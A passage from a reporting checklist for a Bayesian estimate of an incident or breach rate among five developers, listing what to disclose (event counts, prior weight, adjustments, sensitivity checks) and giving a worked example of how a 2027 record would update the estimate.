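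3. The number of events and firm-years in each class, with the source, edition and dates. If the rate is a product of two sources, the estimate should give both numbers and explain who is missing from the denominator.
4. The prior's mean, weight and 90% range, the reason for the weight, and the probability given to each class in a mixture.
5. The developers included in the direct record, the years covered, and how each doubtful incident counted.
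6. Each adjustment for size, time or unrecorded breaches, with a range and a note of which number it multiplies.
7. The result with and without the most doubtful incident, and under at least two classes and two weights.
8. How the next year's record will change the estimate. For the five developers, with a prior mean of 1.3%, a weight of 50 and no time adjustment, a clean 2027 would lower 2.4% to 2.2%, and one more event would raise it to 3.5%.
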